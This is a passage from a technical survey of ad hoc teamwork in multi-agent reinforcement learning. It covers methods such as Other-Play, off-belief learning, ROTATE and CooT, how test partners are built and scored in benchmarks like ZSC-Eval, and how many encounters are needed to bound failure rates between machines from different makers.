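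Unlike self-play, Other-Play looks for the policy that scores best with a copy of itself whose labels have been shuffled at random:

maximise the average, over all symmetries φ, of J(π, φ(π))

Here π is the policy, φ(π) is the same policy after relabelling, and J is the score the two earn together. An agent that always pulls the fourth lever now trains with a partner whose "fourth lever" may be any of the nine, so it earns about 0.11 on average. The odd lever earns 0.9 every time, so an agent trained with Other-Play learns to pull it.

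In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, so the method shuffles the colours that one player sees. If an agent starts using red hints to mean "discard your first card", its partner may see those hints as blue and will not learn the code. Hints about numbers keep their meaning because the rules depend on their order.

Other-Play raised the Hanabi agents' cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 out of 25. The score reached 22.07 when Hu and colleagues also trained the agents to predict which of their own cards they could safely play. The prediction task alone raised the score to more than 17, so conventions about colours cannot be the only reason the original agents failed with strangers.

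Treutlein and colleagues (2021) objected that separately trained Other-Play agents can still break ties between equally good policies differently. In their two-round lever game, repeating and switching work equally well, and neither rule depends on the levers' labels. Other-Play therefore does not favor either, and an agent from one laboratory may repeat while an agent from another switches. Treutlein and colleagues proposed adding a tie-breaking rule that scores the candidate policies without using labels and keeps the one with the highest score. Every laboratory would have to use the same rule.

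*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem earlier, by changing how an agent interprets past moves during training. In ordinary training, an agent works out what a hint means from its partner's current policy. Both policies change together, so the hint can acquire any meaning that helps. In off-belief learning, the agent interprets all past moves as if a fixed base policy had chosen them, usually one that plays at random. If a partner plays at random, a red hint reveals only that certain cards are red. The agent then chooses its action assuming that everyone will play well from now on.

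Past moves therefore carry no hidden meaning, so agents cannot develop an arbitrary code. Hu and colleagues proved that the base policy alone determines the outcome, so laboratories that start from the same base policy should produce agents that play the same way. The laboratories also do not need to list the game's symmetries in advance.

This first version interprets hints too literally because it doesn't consider why a partner gave them. Training again with the new policy as the base corrects this. Agents at the next level can use the fact that a sensible partner tends to point out useful cards. After four levels, agents from separate runs averaged about 23.8 points together, almost as many as with their own training partners. This method outperformed Other-Play in Hanabi, but the laboratories still have to agree on a base policy and preferably on the number of levels.

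### Training with many kinds of partner

In population training, the designer trains the ego agent with many different partners and hopes that a real stranger will resemble some of them. The agents' makers don't have to agree on a method.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced a simple version, fictitious co-play, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained several agents by self-play from different random starting points, so that they would settle on different conventions. They saved a copy of each agent at the beginning, partway through and at the end of its training, which added weak and average players to the population. They then froze all the saved copies and trained the ego agent to play with them.

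Different starting points don't guarantee useful variety, because ten runs may produce ten partners that all call for the same response. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2024) addressed this problem in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*. A minimum coverage set is the smallest set of policies that includes a best response to every possible partner. In one round of the lever game, it contains ten policies, one for each lever. A partner may choose randomly among the levers with any probabilities, but pulling the lever with the highest expected payoff is always a best response. A designer would therefore need only ten training partners, each requiring a different lever. Nobody can compute the coverage set of a complicated game, so Rahman and colleagues trained sets of partners whose best responses approximate it.

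Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) argue in *ROTATE* that fixed populations cover only a small part of the possible behaviour, and that designers choose the partners without considering what the ego agent still has to learn. ROTATE therefore creates new partners throughout training. It measures the ego agent's weakness by its regret, defined here as how much less reward it gets than a best response would with the same partner.

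The method alternates between two steps. First, it freezes the ego agent and trains a new teammate that causes high regret, together with a best response to that teammate. Then it adds the teammate to a collection and trains the ego agent with teammates drawn at random from the whole collection, so that the agent does not forget how to play with earlier ones.

A teammate can also cause high regret by stopping work. For example, a cook might work normally as long as its partner moves exactly as the best response would, but stand still for the rest of the game after any other move. This cook scores well with the best response but almost nothing with the ego agent, so regret is high. The ego agent learns little, however, because nothing it does after its first deviation makes a difference.

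ROTATE removes the reward for this kind of sabotage by measuring regret from the middle of games as well as from the start. The teammate plays with the ego agent for a while, and then the best response takes over from the ego agent. If the teammate has stopped working, the best response scores badly too, so the regret is small. The objective also gives the teammate credit for what it achieves with the best response. When both kinds of starting situation have the same weight w, the teammate's average score with the best response is at least

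w/(w + 1) × (highest attainable) + 1/(w + 1) × (lowest attainable)

If the highest is 100 and the lowest is 0, a weight of 1 guarantees at least 50 and a weight of 4 guarantees at least 80. The guarantee holds only on average over situations that arise in training, and it assumes the teammate has fully optimised its objective, which real training only approximates.

Wang, Nativi and colleagues checked the effect in a small five-round game. Two players earn a point if both choose heads or both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. Either player can also choose sabotage, which loses the team a point and ends the game. Teammates trained to cause regret from the start of the game were almost certain to choose sabotage in more than a third of the 341 situations that can arise before the game ends, while ROTATE's teammates almost never chose it.

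The larger test used five Overcooked kitchens and level-based foraging, in which two agents collect apples on a grid. Wang, Nativi and colleagues compared ROTATE with six other methods, including fictitious co-play. They tested each agent with 9 to 13 held-out teammates per task, some trained by reinforcement learning and others programmed by hand. ROTATE had the best average in five of the six tasks.

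The exception was Asymmetric Advantages, where the best method trained the ego agent with teammates that try to make it fail. An agent trained this way learns to work alone, which is enough in that kitchen. The same method came last in foraging and in Forced Coordination, where no agent can succeed alone. Fictitious co-play did especially well with held-out teammates trained much like its own, so its average depended on how many such teammates the test included.

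In a kitchen called Counter Circuit, increasing the weight on competence made the training teammates easier to work with, but the ego agent did best with strangers at an intermediate weight. In foraging, training with more competent teammates always helped. ROTATE has to train each new teammate and its best response from scratch, which takes a lot of computation.

Methods differ in how often the ego agent practises with its most difficult partners. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, train the agent for the mix of partners that is worst for it. In cooking tasks, they found this more robust than self-play, fictitious play and training a best response. ROTATE draws partners evenly because some difficulties have no solution. Suppose an agent and its partner must pick up different objects, and one possible partner always takes the left object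 while another always takes the right. If the agent has a single attempt and doesn't know which partner it has, it can't do well with both. Training mostly with whichever partner it does worse with would only make it switch back and forth between the two.

In *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) train an agent without a population of partners. They make each partner by mixing the agent's current policy with biased random behaviour, and favour the partners from which the agent can learn most, in practice those with which it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. They report better results than methods with and without populations in foraging, Overcooked and a version of Overcooked with many kitchens. This is surprising because these partners are much simpler than the ones ROTATE trains. If the result holds with partners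 from other makers, elaborate populations may be less necessary than earlier work assumed.

### Adapting from the record of play

A policy trained with a population may still treat every partner alike. To adapt to a partner, an agent has to use what it has seen that partner do. It can learn to do this without a component built for the purpose. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) studied simple networks that carry a memory from one step to the next. The networks came to represent how good their partners were at different tasks, mainly when the networks could influence who did what.

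CooT, short for Coordination Transformer, trains this ability directly. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can adapt its output to examples in its input without changing its internal settings, which is called in-context learning. Wang, Chuang and colleagues began with 36 partners, many with hidden preferences, such as a dislike of picking up dishes, and trained a best response to each. They then gave the transformer a record of five games between a partner and its best response, and trained it to predict what that best response would do in a separate situation from the data.

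CooT starts with an empty record for each new partner, adds each game when it ends, and keeps only the latest five. The researchers tested it over 50 games with each of 10 held-out partners, or 15 in the kitchen with several recipes. The table compares its average scores with those of hidden-utility self-play (a leading population method) and the imitating agent that ignores its partner's history. The last column gives CooT's average share of the score that a best response to the same partner earns.

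| Kitchen | CooT | Hidden-utility self-play | Imitation | CooT's share of best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 129.5 | 134.0 | 108.8 | 62% |
| Coordination Ring | 38.3 | 41.1 | 26.2 | 47% |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 46.0 | 29.4 | 9.0 | 50% |
| Counter Circuit | 28.3 | 21.4 | 10.8 | 30% |
| Bothway Coordination | 101.9 | 55.0 | 99.0 | 96% |

CooT had the highest average score across all five kitchens, with 68.8 points against 56.2 for hidden-utility self-play. In a simulated football task with two unfamiliar teammates, it scored 2.50 goals per game against 1.97 for the next best method, although the results varied considerably between training runs.

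Not all of this lead comes from adaptation. In Bothway Coordination, imitation without a record of the partner did nearly as well as CooT. In Counter Circuit, CooT averaged 21.3 points in its first game with a partner, when it had no record to learn from, and only 22.7 over the first ten games. Adaptation is clearer in Coordination Ring, where CooT averaged 29.6 in the first game and 39.6 over the first five. However, the population method did just as well overall in that layout.

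Wang, Chuang and colleagues also replaced the partner without warning in six trials in Coordination Ring. CooT took one to six games, 3.7 on average, to score as well as it normally would with the new partner. This fits the length of its record, which after five games no longer includes any games with the old partner. Lengthening the record to seven games lowered the average score from 41.1 to 36.0. The best length presumably depends on how often partners change, which a designer may not know.

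A larger test in May 2026 was much less encouraging. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* introduced ICRL4AHT, a benchmark built on the kitchens from OvercookedV2. Each cook sees only the five-by-five square of cells around it, the recipe changes after each delivery, and wrong dishes lose points. The researchers trained agents on about 150 million steps of play with 80 partners produced by reinforcement learning. They then tested the agents with partners that followed hand-written rules, ranging from some that contribute little without help to others that can run the kitchen alone.

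Algorithm distillation trains a transformer on records of other agents gradually improving, so that it learns to improve in the same way. The decision-pretrained transformer, from which CooT was adapted, learns to predict an expert's next action from a record of play. In six familiar kitchens, algorithm distillation averaged 8.1 points and the decision-pretrained transformer averaged 7.4, the same as an agent that moved at random. In two new kitchens, algorithm distillation averaged 2.6 and the decision-pretrained transformer 6.9, both below the random agent's 8.0.

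The paper's conclusion that these methods frequently do worse than random play is too strong for the familiar kitchens. Both methods lost points in one kitchen, which pulls down their averages. In the other five they averaged 11.3 and 12.0, against 8.9 for the random agent. But this small advantage doesn't show much cooperation, because in four of the kitchens the score mostly measured what the partner could do alone. In those four, both methods scored exactly 40 with the most capable partners, nothing with the two least capable groups, and around 10 to 12 with the group in between. The random agent also scored between 35 and 40 with the most capable partners.

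One of the new kitchens provides stronger evidence of failure. With the most capable partners there, the random agent scored 17.9, while algorithm distillation scored 3.3 and the decision-pretrained transformer 2.3. The trained agents evidently got in their partners' way more than the random agent did.

Neither method improved much as it saw more of a partner. On average, the last 20 games of each trial differed little from the first 20. The researchers also showed the agents their partners' actions, extended the record to 10,000 steps and used larger networks. None of these changes produced reliable adaptation, although some helped in particular kitchens.

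The contrast with CooT has several possible causes. CooT's test partners came from the same general procedure as its training partners, while the benchmark's test partners were of a different kind and followed hand-written rules. Yet adaptation stayed weak when the researchers tested held-out partners that had also learned by reinforcement learning, so the hand-written rules can't be the only reason. The benchmark's kitchens also hide more information. CooT's special training data may matter too, because the network can learn from it how the right action depends on the partner. Running CooT on the benchmark would help settle this.

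### Teams with several unfamiliar members

Most of these experiments pair one ego agent with one partner, but a rescue site might have ten robots, four of them from the same maker. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) defined the more general problem, in which a designer controls some members of a team while the number and types of the others vary.

Giving all four robots the same single-agent solution may not work. If the six strangers leave one entrance uncovered, all four may go there. The robots under common control can train together to avoid this, but they don't know in advance how many of them will be present or who else will be on the team.

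In a method called POAM, each controlled agent learns to summarise its teammates by predicting what they observe and do, then uses the summary to choose its actions. In a predator-prey game and in battles from the video game StarCraft II, POAM earned higher team scores than the methods it was compared with and worked better with some unfamiliar teammates. Wang, Nativi and colleagues later extended ROTATE to larger teams and to games with hidden information, and the extended version matched or beat the competing methods.

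### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar situations

Other-Play and off-belief learning assume that strangers fail to coordinate because their conventions clash. Gessler and colleagues attribute much of the failure in Overcooked to unfamiliar situations, because agents trained only with copies of themselves did far better with strangers once they had practised from positions that arise when strangers play together. Varied partners may therefore help partly by leading the agent being trained into more positions, which a designer might create with less effort in other ways.

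Agents can also learn to cooperate with strangers by training in many environments rather than with many partners. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, wrote programs that can generate billions of different solvable tasks, including Overcooked kitchens. They trained agents by self-play on a constant stream of new tasks. Although these agents never trained with a varied population, they worked better with unfamiliar human partners than agents trained by competing methods.

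The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because agents that see many kitchens both become familiar with more situations and lose arbitrary habits. "Always walk clockwise" may suit one circular kitchen and be useless in the next, whereas "give way to the cook carrying soup" works almost everywhere. Jha and colleagues favour the second explanation, arguing that varied tasks encourage general norms. To separate the two, one would have to test whether agents equally familiar with a situation still choose incompatible actions in it.

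The importance of conventions probably differs between games. In the original Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so they rarely need a code to communicate. Hanabi players have to communicate through hints, which makes conventions much more important. But even in Hanabi, the prediction task that Hu and colleagues added greatly improved cross-play without addressing conventions directly. A designer who sees two machines fail together should therefore check whether they can handle the situation at all before trying to make them agree on a protocol. When a program for generating kitchens is available, Unsupervised Partner Design can address both problems at once by selecting partners and kitchens together.

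### What a score in a small game can support

In simulation, researchers can change one part of a training method and keep everything else the same. For example, when Wang, Nativi and colleagues removed ROTATE's collection of earlier teammates, its scores with strangers fell in every task except Asymmetric Advantages. This is good evidence that the collection helps in the other tasks.

It is much harder to conclude that one method is better than another in general, because the ranking changed from kitchen to kitchen and sometimes with the choice of test partners. In Coordination Ring, hidden-utility self-play scored 41.1 to CooT's 38.3 with one set of partners, but 36.1 to CooT's 47.3 with another. Wang, Chuang and colleagues describe the relative performance as stable across sets. With so few partners and large differences between training runs, it would be safer to say that the test doesn't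 show which of the two methods is better in that kitchen.

The strangers are also simpler than many real machines. ROTATE assumes that teammates react only to the current situation, and the partners in the CooT and ICRL4AHT tests keep the same policy throughout. An agent can therefore recover from a bad first game more easily than it could with a partner that remembers that game. None of these results applies to the retaliating or slowly learning partners in the impossibility proofs.

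In addition, a single laboratory usually trains or programs both the agent and its test partners, often with the same software. PLASTIC's teammates from independent developers are an exception. A high score with held-out partners suggests that a trial is worth running for a particular pair of robots from different makers, but the pair may still fail at a task as basic as getting through a doorway.

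## Choosing test partners and scoring the results

An agent's score with unfamiliar partners depends partly on who chose those partners. The tester must also decide how to combine scores from different partners and how many encounters to run, and these decisions can change which agent ranks first.

### The Evaluate procedure

In 2010, Stone and colleagues proposed a procedure called Evaluate for deciding which of two agents is the better ad hoc teammate. The tester needs a set of tasks, a pool of possible teammates and a minimum score. Each round has four steps:

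1. Draw a task at random, such as a football match against a particular opponent.
2. Draw a team of two or more from the pool that reaches the minimum score on this task on average.
3. Remove one member of the team at random.
4. Put the first candidate in the empty place and record the team's score, then do the same with the second candidate.

After many rounds, the candidate with the higher total score is the better teammate. Both candidates face the same tasks with the same teammates, so neither gets an easier test. Each team was competent before it lost a member, which keeps hopeless teams out of the test. The candidates may know the pool of possible teammates in advance, but not which of them they will join. The pool can be infinite if the tester defines it only by limits, such as a top speed of 2 metres per second.

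The procedure sets no minimum difference in total score for one agent to beat another. If scores vary by chance, two identical agents will nearly always end with different totals, so one of them will win. The procedure also adds up raw points, so tasks with high scores count for more than tasks with low ones.

Stone and colleagues limit the verdict to the pool and tasks that the tester used. Suppose the pool contains ten delivery robots that meet in pairs in a corridor, and a pair succeeds only if both robots keep to the same side. Eight keep left and two keep right. The procedure draws only pairs that work, and there are 28 possible pairs of left-keepers and one pair of right-keepers. If each working pair is equally likely, the robot that remains after its partner is removed keeps left in 28 rounds out of 29. A candidate that keeps left will therefore succeed 97 percent of the time, and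 a candidate that keeps right 3 percent. If the pool had eight right-keepers and two left-keepers, the results would be reversed, even though the candidates were the same.

Requiring competence makes this worse. Right-keepers make up a fifth of the pool but appear in only one of 29 rounds. A lone robot with its own convention would never appear, because every pair that includes it fails. The procedure therefore tends to leave out the partners whose conventions are hardest to match.

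### Where test partners come from

Training leaks into a test when the test partners resemble the training partners more closely than real strangers would. This can happen with any source of partners.

Copies of the agent from other training runs are the easiest partners to obtain, and they expose arbitrary conventions well. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a grid game in which four agents start from the same cell and have to occupy four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Agents trained by self-play averaged 990 points with partners from their own run and 77 with partners from other runs.

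An agent that passes this test may still have met only partners similar to those it trained with. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that varying one method's random seeds, training settings and network architectures produced populations of agents that behaved much alike. This is a particular problem for fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with self-play partners, because self-play test partners would be near copies of them.

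Partners from other training methods are usually less familiar. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, define a score for this, inter-algorithm cross-play, which they credit to an earlier paper called *Any-Play*. For two methods A and B, it is the average over many training runs of

½ × [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

Here J is the joint score, A₁ is an agent that method A trained for the first role, and B₂ is an agent that method B trained for the second. The formula covers both ways of assigning the roles because an agent may be good at only one role, for instance in a kitchen where only one cook can reach the pots.

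Kang and colleagues ran such a test in Overcooked. Most earlier methods scored substantially lower with partners trained with other methods than with partners from other runs of the same method. But the partners were still similar, since every method used the same basic learning algorithm and the same kind of network. The researchers left out one method because its agents encode their observations differently, and machines from different makers are likely to differ in such ways.

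The name of a test can also mislead. Ni and colleagues tested their agent in a small signalling game with partners trained by another method, which counts as inter-algorithm cross-play. But that method had also produced the agent's training partners, so the test was closer to one with new random seeds.

A tester who pools agents from several methods also has to decide whether an agent may meet partners from its own method. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes six partners from different methods, each playing with the other five. This excludes each agent's most familiar partner, but it also means that no two agents face the same set of partners. If one partner is unusually easy to work with, every agent benefits except that partner. Wang and colleagues had already warned that cross-play between methods is unfair in one way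 or the other.

Hand-written test partners can still favor a particular training method if their author has that method in mind. In the April 2026 version of *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman and colleagues wrote partners to match the conventions they had observed in their own trained population, so an agent trained with that population would already have met every convention in the test. In the October version, they covered the known conventions of each task evenly and built the partners independently of any training population, so some partners could behave in ways that no tested agent had seen. However, they still generated one group of adaptive partners with the sampling procedure from their own method. Writing partners by hand also takes a lot of work, and it is hard to write enough of them for a complicated task.

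Testing with agents written by independent authors, such as PLASTIC's test teammates, comes closest to a real meeting of strangers. Stone and colleagues suggested pick-up games at RoboCup, in which robots from several entrants would play on one team without any coordination between their programmers. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) included three ready-made bots from Melting Pot, a collection of simulated social tasks. Independent authors may still have reused the same public code, which would make their machines behave similarly. Once a set of test partners is public, later developers can also train their agents with it.

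Human partners are unfamiliar and varied, so they are a useful check on whether artificial partners behave like real strangers. But they are expensive, and nobody can replay the same person thousands of times, so researchers often substitute agents that imitate recordings of human play. Wang and colleagues note that these imitators do not capture the variety of real people, and using them leaks training data into the evaluation if the ego agent learned from the same recordings.

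Finally, designers can leak information about the test partners into a method through the settings they choose. Kang and colleagues chose the two main settings of their method separately for each kitchen, after comparing results in that kitchen. If designers choose settings based on scores with the test partners, those partners have in effect become training partners, and an unbiased result requires a new set of partners.

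### How ZSC-Eval builds its partners

ZSC-Eval is a toolkit that generates test partners automatically and selects a varied set of them. Wang and colleagues assume that a reward can describe what a partner likes and dislikes. They add points or penalties for particular events to the reward of the game itself:

partner's reward = game reward + w₁ × (event 1) + w₂ × (event 2) + …

A weight of −20 on picking up dishes produces a cook that leaves the dishes to its partner, while a weight of +10 on fetching onions produces one that readily fetches them. At most three events have nonzero weights, which rules out very odd combinations. The game's own reward stays in the sum so that the cook is still rewarded for finishing the soup.

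Each of these cooks trains with a second agent that receives only the game reward. The second agent learns to earn as much reward as it can with its peculiar partner, so it serves as an approximate best response. The researchers discard any cook that cannot deliver a single soup even with this second agent. They generate up to 194 candidates per kitchen.

Many of these candidates have the same best response. A cook that never picks up dishes and one that spends all its time on onions behave differently, but both may need a partner who brings the dishes. A test with twenty such cooks would mostly measure one skill. Wang and colleagues therefore select partners by how much the best responses to them differ. Minimum coverage sets apply a similar idea to training.

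One way to choose test partners is to describe the best response to each partner by how often each event occurs when the two play together, then select the set of partners whose best responses have the least similar descriptions. The variety of a set is measured by the determinant of the table of similarities between its best responses. For two best responses whose descriptions have length 1, the determinant is 1 − s², where s is their similarity. Two identical best responses have s = 1 and a variety of 0, so the second adds nothing. With s = 0.6 the variety is 0.64, and two unrelated best responses, with s = 0, reach the maximum of 1.

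The final set contains up to 30 partners, including earlier, less skilled versions of some of them. Each earlier version is chosen so that the best response to it earns about half as much as the best response to the finished partner.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is seriously limited because someone has to list the events in advance, and it is hard to think of everything that could matter. A list of kitchen events can produce a cook that avoids dishes, but it can't directly produce one that stops cooperating after a collision. For real robots, the list would have to cover radio faults, low batteries and people who walk between the machines.

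### Scoring against the best response

Some partners make higher scores possible than others, so raw scores give those partners the most weight. ZSC-Eval instead divides the ego agent's return (its total reward in a game) by the return of the best response to the same partner. The CooT experiments reported a similar measure, the share of a best response's score that the agent achieved.

The choice between points and ratios can reverse a ranking. In this example, two agents each play with two partners, and the ratios are in brackets:

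| | Best response | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong partner | 200 | 150 (0.75) | 190 (0.95) |
| Weak partner | 40 | 38 (0.95) | 10 (0.25) |
| Mean | 120 | 94 (0.85) | 100 (0.60) |

Agent Y has the higher mean return because it scores 40 points more than agent X with the strong partner and only 28 fewer with the weak one. X has the higher mean ratio because Y earns only a quarter of the return possible with the weak partner. A warehouse that pairs its robots with each kind of partner equally often and cares only about total deliveries should choose Y, but someone who wants to know which agent adapts better to an unfamiliar partner should prefer X.

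Ratios have drawbacks too. A loss of 10 points lowers the ratio by 0.25 with the weak partner but by only 0.05 with the strong one, so a little bad luck with weak partners can decide the result. The best response is a trained agent rather than a true optimum, so if its training stopped too early, the ego agent's ratio will be too high and may exceed 1.

A third measure is the difference between an agent's self-play and cross-play scores, which Kang and colleagues report as a sign of how strongly it depends on its own conventions. This measure can mislead, because an agent that plays badly with everyone also has a small difference. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, maximum entropy population training, a variant of fictitious co-play that rewards the training partners for varied behaviour, scored 38 in self-play and 43 in cross-play. Kang and colleagues' own method scored 193 and 160. Its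 difference was larger, at 33 points against 5, but it scored nearly four times as high with partners from other runs.

### Agreement with human partners

To check ZSC-Eval, Wang and colleagues collected usable results from 145 people. Each person played a one-minute game with each of seven agents in two Overcooked kitchens, in random order. The researchers then compared how five training methods ranked with human partners and with three kinds of artificial partner. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, the ranks were as follows:

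| Test partners | Hidden-utility self-play | Maximum entropy | Fictitious co-play | COLE | Self-play | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
| ZSC-Eval | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Imitators of humans | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

COLE, which keeps adding new partners to its population during training, ranked first of five methods when tested with self-play partners, and hidden-utility self-play ranked fourth. The two swapped places with human partners, so a developer who had tested only with self-play partners would have picked the fourth-best method for work with people.

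The correlation is Spearman's, which for five methods equals 1 minus a twentieth of the sum of the squared differences in rank. In Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval swapped only the second and third places, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.90. Partners that imitated humans also reached 0.90 in that kitchen, and self-play partners reached 0.70.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look because only five methods were compared. Plain self-play came last with every kind of partner, as expected. A ranking that put self-play last and ordered the other four methods at random would have an average correlation of 0.50, and it would reach at least 0.90 one time in six. The perfect match in Counter Circuit is stronger evidence, since such a ranking would produce it only one time in 24. The result covers only two small kitchens and human partners, and the methods might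 rank differently with machines from independent makers.

ZSC-Eval also has some leakage between training and testing. Hidden-utility self-play trains its agents with partners built from event-based rewards, much like the test partners. It came first in 48 percent of the toolkit's Overcooked comparisons, compared with 30 percent for the next method. Some of that lead may come from familiarity with this kind of partner. But human partners also ranked it first in Counter Circuit, so the lead can't be entirely an artefact of the test. In Coordination Ring, humans ranked it third, while it came second in ZSC-Eval.

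Tests with the toolkit also showed that an agent may fall furthest short of what is possible with the most capable partners, a weakness that raw points can hide. Wang and colleagues split the test partners into a stronger and a weaker half, according to how well each played with copies of itself. The tested agents came closer to the best response with the weaker half, and training with a larger population helped less with strong partners. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training methods produce too few different kinds of expert. Another possible explanation is that a skilled partner leaves more to gain, so an agent that misses part of the opportunity gets a lower ratio.

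### What later protocols adopted

Later researchers have used partners of this kind but have often returned to scoring results in raw points. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested their agent, TALENTS, with 12 held-out partners trained on event-based rewards. They had trained TALENTS partly with other partners of that type, so the 12 were new to it but came from a familiar generator.

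TALENTS averaged 431 points over four kitchens, compared with 195 for a best-response agent trained on the whole population. In one of those kitchens, Forced Coordination, the best-response agent did better, scoring 70 points to 28 for TALENTS. This has almost no effect on the average because agents can score hundreds of points in the other kitchens.

Yang and colleagues followed ZSC-Eval more closely. They generated 24 candidate partners for each kitchen, selected 12 that behaved differently, and ran 10 games with each. They too reported mean reward. Their agent had the best average in all four kitchens, but in one it led by 25.4 points to 24.0, with standard errors of 8.9 and 4.3, so that lead could easily be due to chance.

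Li and colleagues also tested their agents with 119 people, and Yang and colleagues with 66. In both studies, the agent that did best with artificial partners also did best with people. This supports the use of artificial partners, but only weakly, because each study tested just three agents with people.

Kang and colleagues tested agents with three increasingly difficult groups of partners: those from the same training run, from other runs of the same method, and from other methods. Reporting all three results makes it easier to see where an agent fails. An agent that does poorly even with its own training partners has a problem with the task itself. A sharp drop in performance with partners from other runs suggests that the agent relies on arbitrary conventions or meets situations it has never practised.

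Results from different protocols can still conflict. Wang and colleagues found that plain self-play does well with their test partners in the Forced Coordination kitchen, and concluded that the kitchen is too simple to separate good methods from bad ones. Kang and colleagues found that self-play agents in the same kitchen scored 200 with their own partners but 10 with partners from other runs. The two groups trained their agents differently, so the choice of partners may not be the only reason for the conflict. But a developer who read only one of the papers could easily misjudge how hard that kitchen is.

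### How many encounters a test needs

A benchmark compares average scores, but before two real machines work together, the owner often wants to know how frequently the pair will fail.

If a pair fails in a fraction p of its encounters, and the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 percent and n at 300, this is about 0.049, so a tester who sees no failures in 300 encounters can be 95 percent confident that the pair's failure rate is below about 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a test with no failures is 3 divided by the number of encounters, so showing that a pair fails less than once in a thousand encounters takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure. If the pair fails once during the test, the tester needs about 475 encounters instead of 300 to support the same 1 percent limit.

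Testing one pair of robot designs 300 times is manageable, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Twenty designs form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 different pairs, which need 57,000 encounters, and a twenty-first design adds another 6,000. If the robots work in groups of three, twenty designs form 1,140 possible groups, which need 342,000 encounters.

Even 57,000 encounters, 300 for each of the 190 pairs, don't give 95 percent confidence in all the pairs together. If every pair failed 1 percent of the time, about nine pairs would get through their 300 encounters without a failure. To be 95 percent confident that every passing pair has a failure rate below 1 percent, the tester would need about 820 encounters per pair, or about 156,000 in total.

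These figures assume that the encounters are independent. If two machines contain no randomness and start from the same positions every time, 300 encounters are one encounter repeated 300 times. In real tests, encounters are usually partly independent. Suppose the tester runs 30 encounters at each of ten sites, and the site alone decides whether the pair succeeds. The test then contains ten independent results, and ten successes only show that the failure rate is below about 26 percent.

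The same problem affects benchmarks. For each method and kitchen, Wang and colleagues ran 50 games with each of 20 or 30 partners, and repeated this for five separately trained agents. With 20 partners, that makes 5,000 games, which is plenty for measuring how an agent does with those partners, but the sample for predicting how it will do with a new partner is only 20. Even if the agent did well with all 20, up to 14 percent of new partners might be bad matches. With the 12 partners that Li and colleagues used, the limit is 22 percent. Both limits assume that the test partners are a random sample of the partners the agent will meet later, which is not true of partners chosen for their variety.

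Test results apply only to the software versions that took part. When an update changes one of the 20 designs, the 19 pairs that include it need new evidence, which takes 5,700 encounters. If every maker releases four updates a year and the tester repeats those encounters after each one, the total is 456,000 encounters a year. The tester can do less if a maker can show that an update does not change the relevant behaviour, but that evidence has to come from the software itself.

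Li and colleagues studied a more abrupt change by replacing the partner halfway through a game. One version of their agent did not account for the switch. It kept identifying its partner as the first one, and its reward dropped in the second half. An agent can therefore do well with both the old and the new version of a partner and still fail when one replaces the other during a task.

Rare situations are the hardest to cover. If an exit is blocked in one encounter out of a thousand, there is a 74 percent chance that a test of 300 encounters will not include a blocked exit. The pair might fail every time an exit is blocked and still pass. Its overall failure rate would be 0.1 percent, well below the limit, but a fleet with 10,000 encounters a day would have about ten such failures. Testers can create rare situations on purpose, but only those that somebody has thought of. For a blocked exit,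 300 successes would put an upper limit of about 1 percent on the failure rate in that situation.

### Why averages hide bad pairs

Testing the fleet as a whole takes less effort than testing each pair, but it can hide a pair that always fails. Suppose 189 of the 190 pairs never fail and the remaining pair always does. If all pairs meet equally often, the average failure rate is about 0.5 percent, and a test of 300 encounters between randomly chosen pairs has a 21 percent chance of missing the bad pair. The tester could correctly report a failure rate below 1 percent for the fleet, while a customer who owns those two designs would see them fail in every encounter.

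ZSC-Eval's standard score has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues average only the middle half of the ratios to reduce the influence of extreme results. An agent that failed completely with five of its 20 test partners could therefore still receive a perfect score of 1.0. They also recommend reporting the range of results, but the range they suggest covers only the same middle half. This averaging suits comparisons of training methods, where a few freak results can distort the ranking. It is a poor choice for deciding whether two particular machines can safely work together, because it leaves out the results that matter most.

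A table with the result for every pair is more useful because it shows each bad combination. Kang and colleagues publish such tables for their agents, with one row for each trained agent and one column for each partner. Each entry needs to be based on enough games. The policy-tree study ran five games for each pair and assignment of roles, and with so few games the worst entry in a large table may be due as much to bad luck as to a bad match.

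A tester who can't run 300 encounters for every pair can start with ten. For 190 pairs this takes 1,900 encounters, and any given pair that fails at least 26 percent of the time has at least a 95 percent chance of being exposed. Ten encounters per pair are enough to find most clashes of convention, because these tend to cause frequent failures. The tester can then use the remaining encounters on the pairs that will meet most often, or whose failures would do the most damage.

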